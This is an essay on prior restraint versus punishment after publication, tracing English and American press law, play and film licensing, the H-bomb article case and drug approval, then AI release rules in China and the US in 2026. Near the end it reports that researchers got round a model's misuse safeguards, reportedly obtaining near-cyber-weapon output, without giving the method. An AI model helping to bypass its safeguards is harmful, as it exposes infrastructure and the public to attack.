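Later lawyers treated Blackstone's sentence as a summary of what everyone in his day understood by a free press. The American historian Leonard Levy argued in 1985 that no evidence from the years up to the First Amendment contradicted this, and that nobody in Britain or America saw a conflict between press freedom and the crime of seditious libel until the late 1790s. Bird (2016), in *Liberties of Press and Speech*, tested this against the English books and tracts Levy had cited, ten times as many that he had not, and newspaper essays. Bird concludes that from the 1770s to the early 1790s the dominant view in surviving publications was that press freedom was broad and that the crime of seditious libel conflicted with it. Only a declining minority, led by the Crown's judges, held Blackstone's view. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *William Blackstone*,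 Bird sees Blackstone and Mansfield as defending a losing position on behalf of the monarchy that had made them judges.

Bird's evidence shows that people disagreed with Blackstone's definition of press liberty, but it is less useful for establishing what the law was. People who wrote tracts on the liberty of the press probably wanted more of it, and earlier in the century many others had lobbied for more prosecutions. Mansfield himself presided at Almon's trial in 1770 and applied his own rules, whatever the tracts said. Most likely, Blackstone described the practice of the courts fairly accurately, but presented as settled a definition of liberty that many of his readers rejected.

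The definition became a political issue in the United States. The First Amendment, ratified in 1791, forbids Congress to abridge the freedom of the press. In 1798 Congress passed the Sedition Act, which made it a crime to publish "false, scandalous, and malicious" writing against the government, Congress or the President with intent to defame them. The penalty was up to two years in prison and a fine of up to $2,000. According to First Amendment Watch's *History Speaks*, Henry Lee defended the Act in 1799 by arguing that the Amendment protected only the freedom known to English common law, which was freedom from prior restraint. Supporters could add that the Act was milder than English law, because it let defendants prove that what they had written was true.

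James Madison, who had largely drafted the Amendment, answered them in January 1800 in his *Report on the Virginia Resolutions*. He wrote that a law punishing publications would have "a similar effect" to one authorising previous restraint. He thought it would be a "mockery" to forbid laws that prevented people from publishing but allow laws that punished them afterwards.

Madison thought the definition made sense for England. The English feared the Crown and trusted Parliament, whose power had no legal limit, so their constitution could secure only freedom from the King's licensers. Americans had limited their legislature as well, and needed protection from its penalties. He also thought that allowing truth as a defence gave writers little protection, because even simple facts are troublesome to prove in court and political writing is full of opinions and inferences that nobody can prove.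 The Sedition Act would also be in force for two House elections and one presidential election, and voters could not judge officials properly if it was a crime to bring them into contempt.

Madison argued that punishing publication has a similar effect to licensing it, but he also gave a reason to doubt this. He observed that British newspapers attacked ministers with a freedom that "far exceeds" what the law allowed. The growth in English titles after 1695 also suggests that people publish more under a harsh libel law than under a licenser, at least when the government enforces the law only occasionally. Madison's claim is most convincing when enforcement is rigorous, which is what he feared. He wanted to give up both controls over political writing, because he thought it better to let a few of the press's "noxious branches" grow than to damage the healthy ones by pruning. That is sensible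 when the harm is an insult to the President, but anyone who thinks a harm is too serious to leave alone still has to choose between requiring permission beforehand and punishing people afterward.

### Is prior restraint really worse?

American courts have remained especially hostile to prior restraint, and since *Near v. Minnesota* (1931) they have applied the term to court orders against publication as well as to licensing. The law professor Alexander Bickel gave the best-known reason, which is that the fear of punishment "chills" speech but prior restraint "freezes" it (reported in Duncan, *Prior Restraint*, 2008).

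Thomas Emerson's *The Doctrine of Prior Restraint* (1955) set out the objections to such restraints at length, mainly as they apply to systems in which an official must approve a work before it appears. Three other American law professors, Stephen Barnett, William Mayton and John Jeffries, later replied that heavy punishment after publication may silence more speech than a narrow injunction, a court order forbidding someone to do a particular thing. Mayton's *Toward a Theory of First Amendment Process* (1982) compared the drawbacks of each method in detail. The two sides were partly discussing different restraints, since Emerson was chiefly attacking licensing and his critics were chiefly defending injunctions.

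Emerson argued that a licensing system covers every work, including the great majority that nobody would prosecute. Prosecutors look only at works that come to their attention. Mayton replied that a criminal law affects everyone who might break it. Laws against speech are usually vague, because they concern an effect on readers' minds, which is harder to define than a physical act such as destroying government property. Cautious people therefore avoid anything that might be illegal. They lose little by doing so, since a bookseller nervous about Henry Miller can stock a safer author instead. An injunction, by contrast, restricts only the person and publication it names.

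Much depends on how clear the law is. If it is clear, most people need not worry about prosecution, whereas a licensing system would still make them wait for approval. But hardly anyone who wrote about politics could be sure of being safe under the law that Holt and Mansfield applied.

Licensing can do harm through delay even when the work is approved. A licenser who holds a news report for a month has ruined it, as Ridpath complained in 1696. Emerson added that delay is especially serious when someone has invested heavily in a work, such as a film. The critics have no good reply to this. A threat of punishment may stop a timid publisher altogether, but it does not delay one who is willing to take the risk, and even a narrow injunction delays the publication it covers.

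**The censor's incentives.** Emerson thought this was perhaps the most important reason. "The function of the censor is to censor", he wrote, and an official whose career depends on finding things to suppress will find them. Refusing also takes only a "stroke of the pen", whereas a prosecutor has to spend time, money and staff. Emerson admitted that nobody seemed to have studied the psychology of censors properly, and relied on history and common experience. The stories tend to be odd, and are weak evidence about the average censor. Mayton mentions one in Memphis who banned films showing train robberies, apparently because he had been through one in his youth. In England, censors more often failed by not finishing the book. The unequal consequences for the censor of approving and refusing are better evidence, because they would affect a sensible official too.

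Mayton agreed that officials make poor censors, but argued that prosecutors can suppress speech almost as easily by making threats. A district attorney in Atlanta prosecuted distributors of sexual books, magazines and films so relentlessly that they agreed to stop selling what he disliked in return for his dropping some forty cases. They gave in because they could not afford to go on fighting, not because a jury had found the material obscene. In North Carolina, a sheriff announced that he considered all films obscene except those recommended for general audiences. Cinemas obeyed him until their business suffered and they went to court. Even Thomas Jefferson, whose party had opposed the Sedition Act, wrote as President in 1803 that "a few prosecutions of the most prominent offenders would have a wholesome effect".

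A licenser decides alone, while a prosecutor must overcome the presumption of innocence and persuade a jury. The need to persuade a jury protected several printers in England and New York. Mayton's best argument is that it does nothing for a writer who is too frightened to publish, because he never comes to trial and no judge considers whether the law even applied to him. Before a court grants an injunction, Mayton says, the government has to justify it against an opponent, and a publisher accused of disobeying it gets a second hearing, with a jury if the charge is criminal contempt. Blackstone accepted suppression after "a fair and impartial trial", and Mayton thinks an injunction follows such a trial. Duncan quotes another law professor, Nowak, who argues instead that injunctions are more open to abuse because the procedure is quicker and the standard of proof is lower.

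Few people hear about a manuscript that an official has refused, so few can criticise his reasons. A trial after publication is public, but fear of one can lead writers to censor themselves. Self-censorship is even more secret than a licenser's refusal, because it may leave no record.

Emerson also reported an argument in favour of licensing: it lets a publisher know in advance what he may publish, and some publishers preferred that to risking prison. He thought the public lost out, because it would hear less from bolder people willing to take the risk. Mayton gave more weight to what publishers wanted. In 1927 New York theatre owners faced closure for a season if a play turned out to be obscene, and a hint of prosecution was enough to make an owner withdraw one. The owners of one play wanted certainty from a judge rather than a licenser, so they asked a court to rule beforehand. The court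 refused, saying that it would become a censor of drama.

In 1963 the Supreme Court had to decide when threats of prosecution amount to licensing. A Rhode Island commission had written to a book distributor, listing titles it considered obscene and warning that it would recommend prosecution if he kept selling them. He withdrew them. The majority called this a prior administrative restraint, although the commission could not forbid anything. Justice Harlan objected that the distributor could have ignored the letters and waited for a trial, like anyone else who faces a criminal law. Mayton agrees with Harlan about how the scheme worked, and concludes that licensing and punishment both depend on the fear of prosecution. This is true, but as Emerson pointed out, a licensing offence is much easier to prove, so people have more reason to fear prosecution under licensing.

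In 1971, while publishing a secret government history of the Vietnam War, the *New York Times* announced that it would not abide by an ambiguous espionage statute but would obey an injunction. Mayton counts this in favour of injunctions because it shows how effective a precise order can be. It also supports Bickel, since the threat of punishment had not stopped the newspaper but an order would.

Emerson conceded that severe punishments, ruthlessly enforced, could obstruct legitimate speech more than licensing does, and the critics' best examples are of this kind. Scordato (1989) goes further, arguing that the usual reasons for treating prior restraint as worse are logically incoherent. That seems too strong as a claim about licensing. The critics make a good case that a court order against one publication can silence less than a vague law with heavy penalties, but they don't make a case for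 requiring everyone to ask an official first. Jeffries, like Mayton, accepted most of the objections to official licensing but doubted that they applied to injunctions. This distinction is useful for AI, because pre-release approval would resemble the licenser's power, while a power to suspend a particular model would be closer to an injunction. Emerson's points about delay and how easily officials can refuse also apply to permits that have nothing to do with speech.

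### Limits on punishment

Blackstone's definition sets no limit on punishment after publication. The Supreme Court set one for the United States in *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964). In 1960, supporters of Martin Luther King bought a full-page advertisement in the *Times* to raise money for his legal defence. It described how the police had treated protesters in Montgomery, Alabama, and got several details wrong. L. B. Sullivan, the city commissioner responsible for the police, sued for libel, although the advertisement did not name him. An Alabama jury awarded him $500,000, a thousand times the maximum fine under the state's criminal libel law.

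The Supreme Court overturned the award unanimously. It held that a public official cannot recover damages for a false statement about his official conduct unless he proves that the defendant knew it was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. The Court reasoned that if critics had to guarantee every fact, they would hold back true statements they were not sure they could prove. It added that the fear of large damages might inhibit them more than the fear of prosecution. Justice Brennan, who wrote the opinion, drew on Madison's Report and said that history had condemned the Sedition Act even though the Court had never ruled on it. Later in 1964 the Court applied the same rule to criminal libel of officials.

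Modern press freedom in America therefore goes further than Blackstone's rule, because it limits punishment after publication as well as restraint before it. It also leaves some injured people without a remedy. *How Two Rights Made a Wrong*, an essay described on the Yale Law Journal's *First Amendment* page, argues that the *Sullivan* rule gives public figures a "near-impossible task" in states that also have anti-SLAPP laws, which let courts dismiss weak suits over speech early. Claimants must then produce facts about the defendant's state of mind before they can demand his documents.

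Under *Sullivan*, a newspaper that damages an official's reputation through mere negligence, meaning a failure to take reasonable care, owes him nothing. People who want to hold AI developers liable generally want them to pay at least for negligence, so their proposals are closer to Blackstone's rule than to the freedom American newspapers now have. They also want some of the caution that the Court was trying to prevent, because they want the fear of damages to stop developers from releasing dangerous models. But as with Alabama's libel law, the same fear may also stop developers from releasing models that would have done no harm.

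## Where has the law still required permission in advance, and why?

Blackstone's rule covered only printing. When he published it in 1769, British theatres could not lawfully stage a new play until a royal official had had the chance to read the script and forbid it. This system lasted until 1968. American courts extended the rule against prior restraint, but they also allowed exceptions for films and military secrets. After a poisonous medicine killed about a hundred people, Congress moved in the opposite direction from the Parliament of 1695 and began to require evidence that medicines were safe before they could be sold. Anyone who defends one of these exceptions has to name a harm and explain why punishing somebody afterwards would be too late, and some of these explanations are much better than others.

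### Plays

Robert Walpole, the chief minister, got a new Licensing Act through Parliament in 1737, after Henry Fielding and other playwrights had mocked him on the London stage. Theatre managers had to send every new play, and every addition to an old one, to the Lord Chamberlain, a senior officer of the royal household, at least fourteen days before the first performance. He could forbid a performance without giving a reason, and the Act provided no appeal. Anyone who performed a forbidden play faced a £50 penalty.

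Lord Chesterfield opposed the bill in the House of Lords with much the same argument that the Commons had used in 1695. In the printed version of his speech, he said that the existing law could already punish actors who went too far. He also predicted that authors would print the plays they could not stage, and he was soon proved right. In 1739 the Lord Chamberlain refused Henry Brooke's *Gustavus Vasa*, a tragedy whose wicked minister resembled Walpole, and Brooke sold the text to subscribers instead. Chesterfield was wrong, however, to predict that ministers would then want to license the press as well.

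The usual reason for treating plays differently was that an audience is a crowd. People in a theatre hear the lines together, with an actor's delivery, and may react at once, whereas a reader is alone and can put the book down. This suggests that a play can do harm faster than a pamphlet, but not that punishment would fail to deter the people staging it. Actors and managers were easier to catch than printers, since they had to appear at an advertised place and time. Walpole's difficulty was probably that ridicule is awkward to prosecute, because the Attorney General would have had to explain to a London jury which comic villain represented the King's chief minister.

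In 1843 Parliament allowed the Lord Chamberlain to forbid plays only to protect good manners, decorum or the public peace. Dramatists, including Bernard Shaw, asked a parliamentary committee in 1909 to end the system. Theatre managers mostly wanted to keep it, because a licence in practice protected them from prosecution. Emerson found the same preference for certainty among some publishers. The committee recommended making licences optional, but the recommendation was not adopted.

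The Theatres Act 1968 abolished the licensing of scripts and left plays to the criminal law, though the main prosecutions needed the Attorney General's consent. Local councils went on licensing theatre buildings and could set conditions for physical safety, but not for what the actors said. Parliament thus still required permission in advance to guard against fire, where a prosecution would come too late for the audience, but no longer to guard against offence.

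### Films

Several American states and cities had boards that reviewed films before the public saw them. Maryland's could refuse a film that was obscene, or that tended to "debase or corrupt morals or incite to crimes", though newsreels were exempt. *Freedman v. Maryland*, a reference article from Middle Tennessee State University, describes how Ronald Freedman, a Baltimore theatre owner, set out to test the law in 1962. He showed *Revenge at Daybreak*, a French film about an Irish rising, without submitting it to the board. The state admitted that it would have licensed the film, but still convicted him of showing it without a licence, much as printers could be punished under the Act of 1662 for printing without one.

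Four years before deciding Freedman's case, the U.S. Supreme Court had narrowly upheld the requirement that exhibitors submit films for approval, rejecting the claim that they may show any film at least once, whatever is in it. Freedman therefore challenged Maryland's procedure. The censorship board had no deadline for its decisions. If it refused a film, the exhibitor had to go to court and prove the board wrong, and he could not show the film in the meantime. In the one reported case with dates, the first judgment came after four months and the final one after six. Maryland's highest court had overturned the board in every reported case, but few exhibitors had enough at stake in a single film to go to court.

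In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965) the Court reversed the conviction and set conditions for any system of film censorship. The censor must prove that the Constitution does not protect the film, and must either license it or go to court to stop it within a short period fixed by law. Any ban before the court's final decision may only preserve the status quo, and only for the shortest fixed period that allows a sound decision. The court must also decide promptly. Justice Brennan cited Emerson on the incentives of censors and reasoned that an independent court would be more sensitive to free expression than a censor.

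Under the Act of 1662, a licenser could stop a book by refusing permission or not responding. Under the *Freedman* safeguards, a film censor had to persuade a judge, and quickly, which made him more like a prosecutor who had seen the film early. In 1968 the U.S. Supreme Court found Chicago's procedure too slow because it took 50 to 57 days before the city went to court. Maryland rewrote its law to comply with *Freedman* and kept its board until 1981. Justice Douglas, who wanted no film censors at all, complained in a later Supreme Court case that the cost and delay of fighting a refusal still discouraged exhibitors.

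The Court said that a state might need to see films in advance to prevent every showing of those the Constitution did not protect, but it never really explained why the first showing of an obscene film was so harmful that prosecution would come too late. Maryland feared a slow corruption of morals, which a single showing was unlikely to cause. The system was tolerable because a court could quickly correct a mistaken refusal. Quick court review could matter for AI too if a court ever treated releasing a model as a form of speech.

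### Troop ships and the Pentagon Papers

The exception for military secrets began as a remark in a case about a scandal sheet. Jay Near's *Saturday Press* accused Minneapolis officials of protecting gangsters and printed abuse of Jews alongside the accusations. A judge shut it down under a 1925 Minnesota law that allowed a "malicious, scandalous and defamatory" newspaper to be closed as a public nuisance. The Supreme Court struck down the law by five votes to four in *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), according to Oregon State University's *Press Freedoms*. Chief Justice Hughes wrote that the proper remedy for abuses of press freedom was punishment after publication.

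But he added that the protection was not unlimited. In wartime, he wrote, nobody would question that a government might stop a newspaper from publishing "the sailing dates of transports or the number and location of troops". Hughes gave no reason, presumably because he thought it obvious. An enemy who reads the date can sink the ship within days, and punishing the editor afterwards will not undo the deaths. The example is also unusually easy for a censor, because he can tell at a glance whether a paragraph contains a sailing date, the secret expires when the ship arrives, and readers can argue about the war without it.

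Forty years later the government tried to extend the exception well beyond sailing dates. In June 1971 it asked the courts to stop the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* from publishing the Pentagon Papers, the secret history of the Vietnam War. The Supreme Court refused by six votes to three. In a short unsigned opinion, it said only that the government had not met its heavy burden of justification. All nine justices wrote separately, so the case has no single agreed test. Justice Brennan wanted proof that publication would inevitably and immediately cause something comparable to endangering a troop ship already at sea. Justice Stewart, joined by Justice White, asked whether disclosure would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage". Lawyers usually quote Stewart's test, because the government could not have won without his and White's votes.

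Stewart's wording sets a demanding test for when punishment would come too late. If the damage is repairable, a later remedy may be enough, and if it is not immediate, the government has time to respond in another way. The word "surely" rules out a ban based on a guess. White added that he would have no difficulty upholding criminal convictions on facts that would not justify stopping publication, which is very close to Blackstone's position. The government never prosecuted either newspaper. It did prosecute Daniel Ellsberg, who had given them the papers, but a judge dismissed the case in 1973 because of government misconduct.

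### The hydrogen bomb article

In early 1979 *The Progressive*, a small political magazine in Wisconsin, was preparing to publish Howard Morland's article "The H-Bomb Secret: How We Got It, Why We're Telling It". Morland wanted to show that official secrecy about nuclear weapons did not make anyone safer, and he said he had used only public sources. The government offered to rewrite the article without the technical parts. According to *The H-Bomb Case*, an account of the dispute, the magazine refused, and on 9 March Judge Robert Warren temporarily barred it from publishing the technical parts.

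The government relied on the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which lets a court stop anyone from disclosing "restricted data" about nuclear weapons if that person has reason to believe it will be used to injure the United States or help a foreign country. Restricted data includes almost any information about the weapons' design. MTSU's *United States v. Progressive, Inc* explains that such information is "born secret", meaning that it is classified from the moment someone thinks of it, even if that person is a private citizen who worked it out from reading in a library.

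Later in March, Warren granted a preliminary injunction, which was to last until a full trial. In his opinion in *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979), in the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin, he was franker about his doubts than judges usually are. He had read many affidavits in which eminent people contradicted one another, and he decided against appointing a panel of experts because it would only add more opinions. He accepted that nobody could build a hydrogen bomb in a basement from a magazine article. But he found ideas in the article that he could not find in public sources, and thought it might help a medium-sized country build a bomb sooner. Only five countries had the weapon a quarter of a century after the first test, and he thought even a delay could matter. He also saw no reason why the public needed technical details to debate nuclear policy.

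Warren then compared the two mistakes he might make. If he wrongly ruled against the magazine, he would seriously infringe freedom of the press, and as far as he knew no American court had restrained a publication in this way. If he wrongly ruled against the government, he "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all". He wrote that people can overthrow a dictator, repeal a bad law or correct a judge's error, but "only when human life is at stake are such corrections impossible". He called this a "disparity of risk", and concluded that publishing the article was like publishing the troop movements in *Near*.

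The comparison is a serious argument for requiring permission when a mistake cannot be undone, but it leaves out how likely each mistake is to cause harm. An injunction was certain to restrict the magazine, while the article could lead to nuclear war only through a long chain of further events. If only the size of the worst outcome counted, a judge would have to ban anything with the slightest chance of contributing to it. Stewart's test avoids this by requiring harm that will surely and immediately follow. Warren said that the government had met that test, but he found only that the article could "possibly" speed up a programme that would still need a large industry and a team of scientists. He had applied a weaker test, in which a very large harm makes up for a doubtful connection between the publication and the harm.

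That weaker test may still be the right one for weapons of this kind, since nobody would want to wait for proof that a city will surely be destroyed. Warren's order was also narrow, and left the magazine free to publish everything else it had to say about secrecy. The Federation of American Scientists, which urged the two sides to settle, warned him that other technologies might raise the same conflict, such as recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different sources.

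In practice, the injunction failed because a newspaper printed similar information. In June the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin held a closed hearing on a motion to lift the injunction, after a researcher had found relevant government reports on the open shelves of a library at Los Alamos, the weapons laboratory. Warren refused the motion. The magazine had also appealed, but before the appeal court could rule, Charles Hansen, a computer programmer who objected to the government's handling of the case, set out similar information in a letter to a senator. A Madison newspaper, the *Press Connection*, printed the letter on 16 September 1979, and the government abandoned the case the next day. *The Progressive* published Morland's article that autumn, after the injunction had delayed it by about six months.

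Warren had assumed that the information would stay secret if he refused permission to publish it. But his order applied only to one magazine and its staff, so it could not stop a stranger who worked out the same things from publishing them. A ban was attractive because publication could not be undone, but for the same reason the ban was useless once the letter was in print. No country is known to have built a bomb with the article's help, though one that had would be unlikely to say so. Because the case ended before the appeal court ruled, Warren's reasoning remains the view of one trial judge.

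### Medicines

Medicines give a much better test of whether punishment can come too late, because the harm happened and people counted the dead. Under the Food and Drugs Act of 1906, an American company could sell a new medicine without testing it. The law punished adulteration and false labelling. David Cavers, a law professor who had helped to draft the bill that replaced the 1906 Act, describes the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) of that period in *The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938* as a policing organisation that acted "after the event". He and his colleagues did not propose a general licensing system, which he thought politically impossible and perhaps beyond the science of the time.

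Doctors had been safely giving sulfanilamide, a valuable new drug for streptococcal infections, as tablets and powder. In 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company of Tennessee heard that customers wanted a liquid. According to *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death*, a history for the FDA's magazine (Ballentine, 1981), the company's chief chemist found that the drug would dissolve in diethylene glycol, a chemical used as antifreeze. The company checked the mixture's flavour, appearance and fragrance, but not its toxicity, and sent out 633 shipments of "Elixir Sulfanilamide" from early September. Reports of deaths reached the American Medical Association on 11 October and the FDA three days later.

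The FDA put nearly all of its 239 inspectors and chemists on the search. Some pharmacists had sold the elixir without knowing the buyers' names, and one prescription identified the patient only as "Betty Jane, 9 months old". In South Carolina an inspector found a bottle on the grave of a man who had drunk from it. The searchers recovered about 234 of the 240 gallons, and patients had drunk the rest. Many of the victims were children with sore throats. Cavers, writing soon afterwards, put the deaths at "at least 73, perhaps over 90". Among later sources, Ballentine gives more than 100, in 15 states, and *The Role of the Food and Drug Administration in Drug Development* gives 105.

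The FDA could seize the medicine only because of its name. An elixir was supposed to contain alcohol, and this one had none, so the label was false. If Massengill had called it a "solution", Ballentine says, the FDA would have had no legal power to take it back. The official notice, the National Library of Medicine's *Adulteration and misbranding of Elixir Sulfanilamide*, lists charges of both adulteration and misbranding against the owner, Samuel Massengill, though accounts of the case often mention only misbranding. Neither charge made him answer for the deaths. He pleaded guilty and paid $16,800. A second National Library of Medicine notice records another guilty plea and a fine of $9,300. The fines total $26,100, or roughly $250 for each person killed.

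Private lawsuits cost him far more. By October 1938, TIME's *Massengill Pays* reported, victims' families had collected over $150,000, and EBSCO's *Elixir sulfanilamide scandal* puts the eventual payments at more than half a million. The company therefore faced substantial liability and had strong commercial reasons not to poison its customers, but neither prevented the deaths, because nobody there had thought to find out whether the product was dangerous. Massengill said his firm could not have foreseen the results, but a few animal tests or a look at the medical journals would have revealed them. The threat of damages can make a company avoid a danger it knows about, but it works less well when the company has not checked for dangers.

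Congress had been arguing over a new food and drug law since 1933. According to Cavers, none of the earlier bills would necessarily have prevented the disaster, so Senator Royal Copeland afterwards introduced one that barred new drugs from sale until the government had found them not unsafe. The final law, the *Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act* (1938), was milder. Before selling a new drug, a company had to file full reports of its safety investigations, along with the drug's composition, manufacturing methods and proposed label. The application took effect on the sixtieth day unless the Secretary of Agriculture, who was then responsible for the FDA, refused it or postponed the decision to as late as 180 days after filing. *Part II* of the FDA's history of the Act calls this "pre-market approval", although at first an application could take effect without the Secretary acting on it. Selling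 a new drug without an effective application was a crime even if the drug harmed nobody.

The Secretary could refuse an application because the tests were inadequate or because they did not show that the drug was safe, so the company had to prove safety. If it appealed, the court had to accept his findings of fact as long as substantial evidence supported them. After *Freedman*, by contrast, a film censor had to prove his case to a judge, who decided the matter independently. The difference makes sense if a wrongly approved drug kills people and a wrongly licensed film only offends them. The Act also let the Secretary suspend a drug if later experience showed it was unsafe, so he could correct a mistaken approval.

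Congress tightened the rule in 1962, after the sedative thalidomide caused severe birth defects in countries that had allowed it. The 1938 Act had let the FDA keep the drug off the American market by asking for more evidence. Since the 1962 change, as the U.S. Code's *New drugs* (2016) shows, a company has needed the FDA's actual approval to sell a new drug and can no longer treat the agency's silence as approval.

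Requiring evidence first can cause a harm that Warren did not have to consider. He could treat a wrong refusal as a loss of liberty and a wrong permission as a loss of life, but with medicines both mistakes can kill. Sulfanilamide tablets were saving patients in the same months that the elixir was poisoning others. An official who had held back the tablets for another year of tests would have let some of those patients die, and nobody could have traced their deaths to him as easily as the FDA traced the elixir to Massengill.

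## Which governments have required approval before an AI model is released?

China comes closest to requiring official approval before an AI model is released. American law requires such approval to sell a new drug but not to release a model. Yet in June 2026 the US government made one company withdraw two models and decided which customers another company could serve first. Both steps came within a month of an order in which President Trump disclaimed any licensing requirement.

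People use the word "licensing" for several arrangements. Pre-release approval makes it illegal to release a model until an authority permits it, as the Act of 1662 did for books. In a voluntary review, officials examine the model before release, but the developer may lawfully decline the review or release the model whatever they find. Under a power to suspend, the developer can release a model without permission, but officials can stop it afterwards. If a developer expects officials to suspend its model because it declined a review, it has good reason to treat the review as compulsory.

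### China's filing system

China's main rules are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, issued with six other agencies in 2023. They cover services offered to the public in mainland China, but not research or a company's internal use. If a service could shape public opinion or mobilise people, its provider must carry out a security assessment and file with the regulator. Officials treat most public chatbots as such services.

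Formally this is a filing rather than a licence, and the older rules on recommendation algorithms, to which the Measures refer, let a company file shortly after its service had started. In practice, the CAC examines a chatbot before the public can use it. The search company Baidu showed its Ernie Bot in March 2023 but did not open it to everyone until 31 August, after the regulator had cleared a first group of models.

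China's tests are unusually specific. A technical document of February 2024 lists 31 kinds of risk, from inciting subversion of the state to discrimination and breach of copyright. The company writes at least 2,000 test questions and draws at least 1,000 at random, and at least 90 percent of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 percent of a sample of questions it ought to refuse. It may refuse no more than 5 percent of a sample it ought to answer, so a company cannot pass with a chatbot that refuses everything. A national standard based on this document took effect in November 2025.

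Officials also test the model with their own questions. The *Financial Times* reported in July 2024 that one Chinese AI company had failed the first time without a clear reason, asked its competitors what to change, and passed after several months, according to an employee. The CAC had listed 302 services by the end of 2024, and the total passed 600 in late 2025. An application built on a listed model needs only a simpler local registration. The CAC publishes only the services it accepts, so outsiders cannot calculate how often it rejects them.

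China's system is the closest match in this section to the Act of 1662, partly because its main purpose is also to control what people read. It is weaker evidence about whether approval can prevent a physical disaster, since most of the questions concern forbidden or harmful content. It applies to services offered to the public, so a company that only posts an open-weight model for download does not clearly have to file, although nobody can recall such a model once people have copied it.

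### Proposals that came to nothing

India's stated requirements briefly went further than China's. On 1 March 2024, India's technology ministry told online platforms to get the government's explicit permission before offering Indian users AI models that were unreliable or still being tested. Start-ups and investors objected, and the ministry dropped the requirement two weeks later.

In the United States, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told a Senate committee in May 2023 that a new agency should license the most capable models and have the power to revoke licences. That September, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a plan for a licensing body, which Congress did not enact. President Biden's order of October 2023 required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests, but not to get approval before release. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

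### The order of 2 June 2026

The Trump administration first removed rules on AI. It changed course in 2026, when new models became good enough at finding and exploiting software flaws to alarm officials. On 2 June, the President signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which gave several departments sixty days to set up a review system.

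They were to design a classified test of a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence, would decide how capable a model had to be to count as a "covered frontier model". Under a voluntary framework, a developer could ask whether its model was covered, and give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners". Officials would help choose those partners, who would use the model early to strengthen critical infrastructure such as banks and hospitals. The public could wait longer than 30 days, since the partners would get the model first. According to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a draft in May had allowed the government 90 days, and some industry officials had wanted 14.

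The order expressly rules out interpreting this section to authorize a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". It also creates no right that anyone could enforce against the government in court. A developer could therefore ignore the framework without breaking any law, but one that took part could not use the order to make officials keep to the 30 days.

### The directive of 12 June

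On 9 June the AI company Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Claude Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against misuse. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of organisations that defend computer systems. The US government had helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch. According to Axios reporting cited in Brown's *The White House vs. Anthropic's New AI Model*, Anthropic had notified the government several times and officials had not objected.

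On 12 June, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. The letter gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

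The concern began when researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, found a way round some of Fable's safeguards. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) sets out the government's case as presented by David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI. According to Sacks, a credible partner of both sides had shown that users could get round the safeguards and obtain something close to a cyber weapon. He said officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and it refused. In his account, the directive was a reluctant last resort against a company that put its product ahead of safety.

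Anthropic replied that the technique was narrow and had revealed only minor, known flaws, which other companies' public models could also find. It argued that if one such finding justified a recall, no frontier developer could release anything. The disagreement was partly about how much risk to accept, since Anthropic had said at launch that no safeguard was perfect. The government never published its evidence, and almost everything known about the technique comes from Anthropic, which had an interest in playing it down.

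### Was the directive lawful?

Commerce relied on export-control law rather than claiming a general power to suspend dangerous models. That law lets it require a licence for a particular export by sending the company a private "is informed" letter, without public consultation. It had already used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. Rozenshtein calls the authority plausible on its face, and says the government had never before used export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

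Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the regulation Commerce cited concerns military-intelligence use by people from certain countries, including Russia and China, but the directive covered foreigners from every country. Commerce also cited a statute on interim controls for emerging technologies essential to national security.

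The harder problem was whether anyone had exported anything. When a Canadian types a question into Fable, the model stays on a server and only an answer is sent back. Export rules treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, but Commerce had said in 2016 that merely having potential access to technology is not a release. It had also classed cloud computing as a service outside the rules. A company that sent a foreign employee the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, would find it much harder to argue that it had exported nothing.

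The Commerce Department could answer that a foreign laboratory can send a model huge numbers of questions and train a copy on the replies, a method called distillation, which Anthropic itself had complained about. But as the Harvard essay notes, engineers can also work backwards from a finished program to its source code, and the rules do not treat giving a foreigner the finished program as a release. In January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought existing law did not adequately cover it. The directive looks legally doubtful, though not absurd.

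Legion, an Anthropic customer that makes software for lawsuits, challenged the directive in court before Anthropic did. It sued in the federal court in Washington on 23 June because its developers included Canadians working from Canada. In its complaint, quoted by The Next Web (2026), Legion called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential", arguing that a company that fell behind during a suspension could not catch up. It asked the court to set the directive aside on the grounds that Commerce had exceeded its powers under the export statutes. It made no First Amendment claim, according to the news site SAN. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, and no court is known to have ruled on whether they were lawful.

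### How Anthropic got its models back

Anthropic spent the next two weeks working to satisfy the government. On 26 June the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, let a list of organisations and their foreign employees use Mythos 5 again, along with Anthropic's own foreign employees. Lutnick wrote that "appropriate safeguards" were now in place for certain trusted partners, according to the letter quoted in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026). He removed the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable became available to the public again on 1 July, nearly three weeks after the earlier letter.

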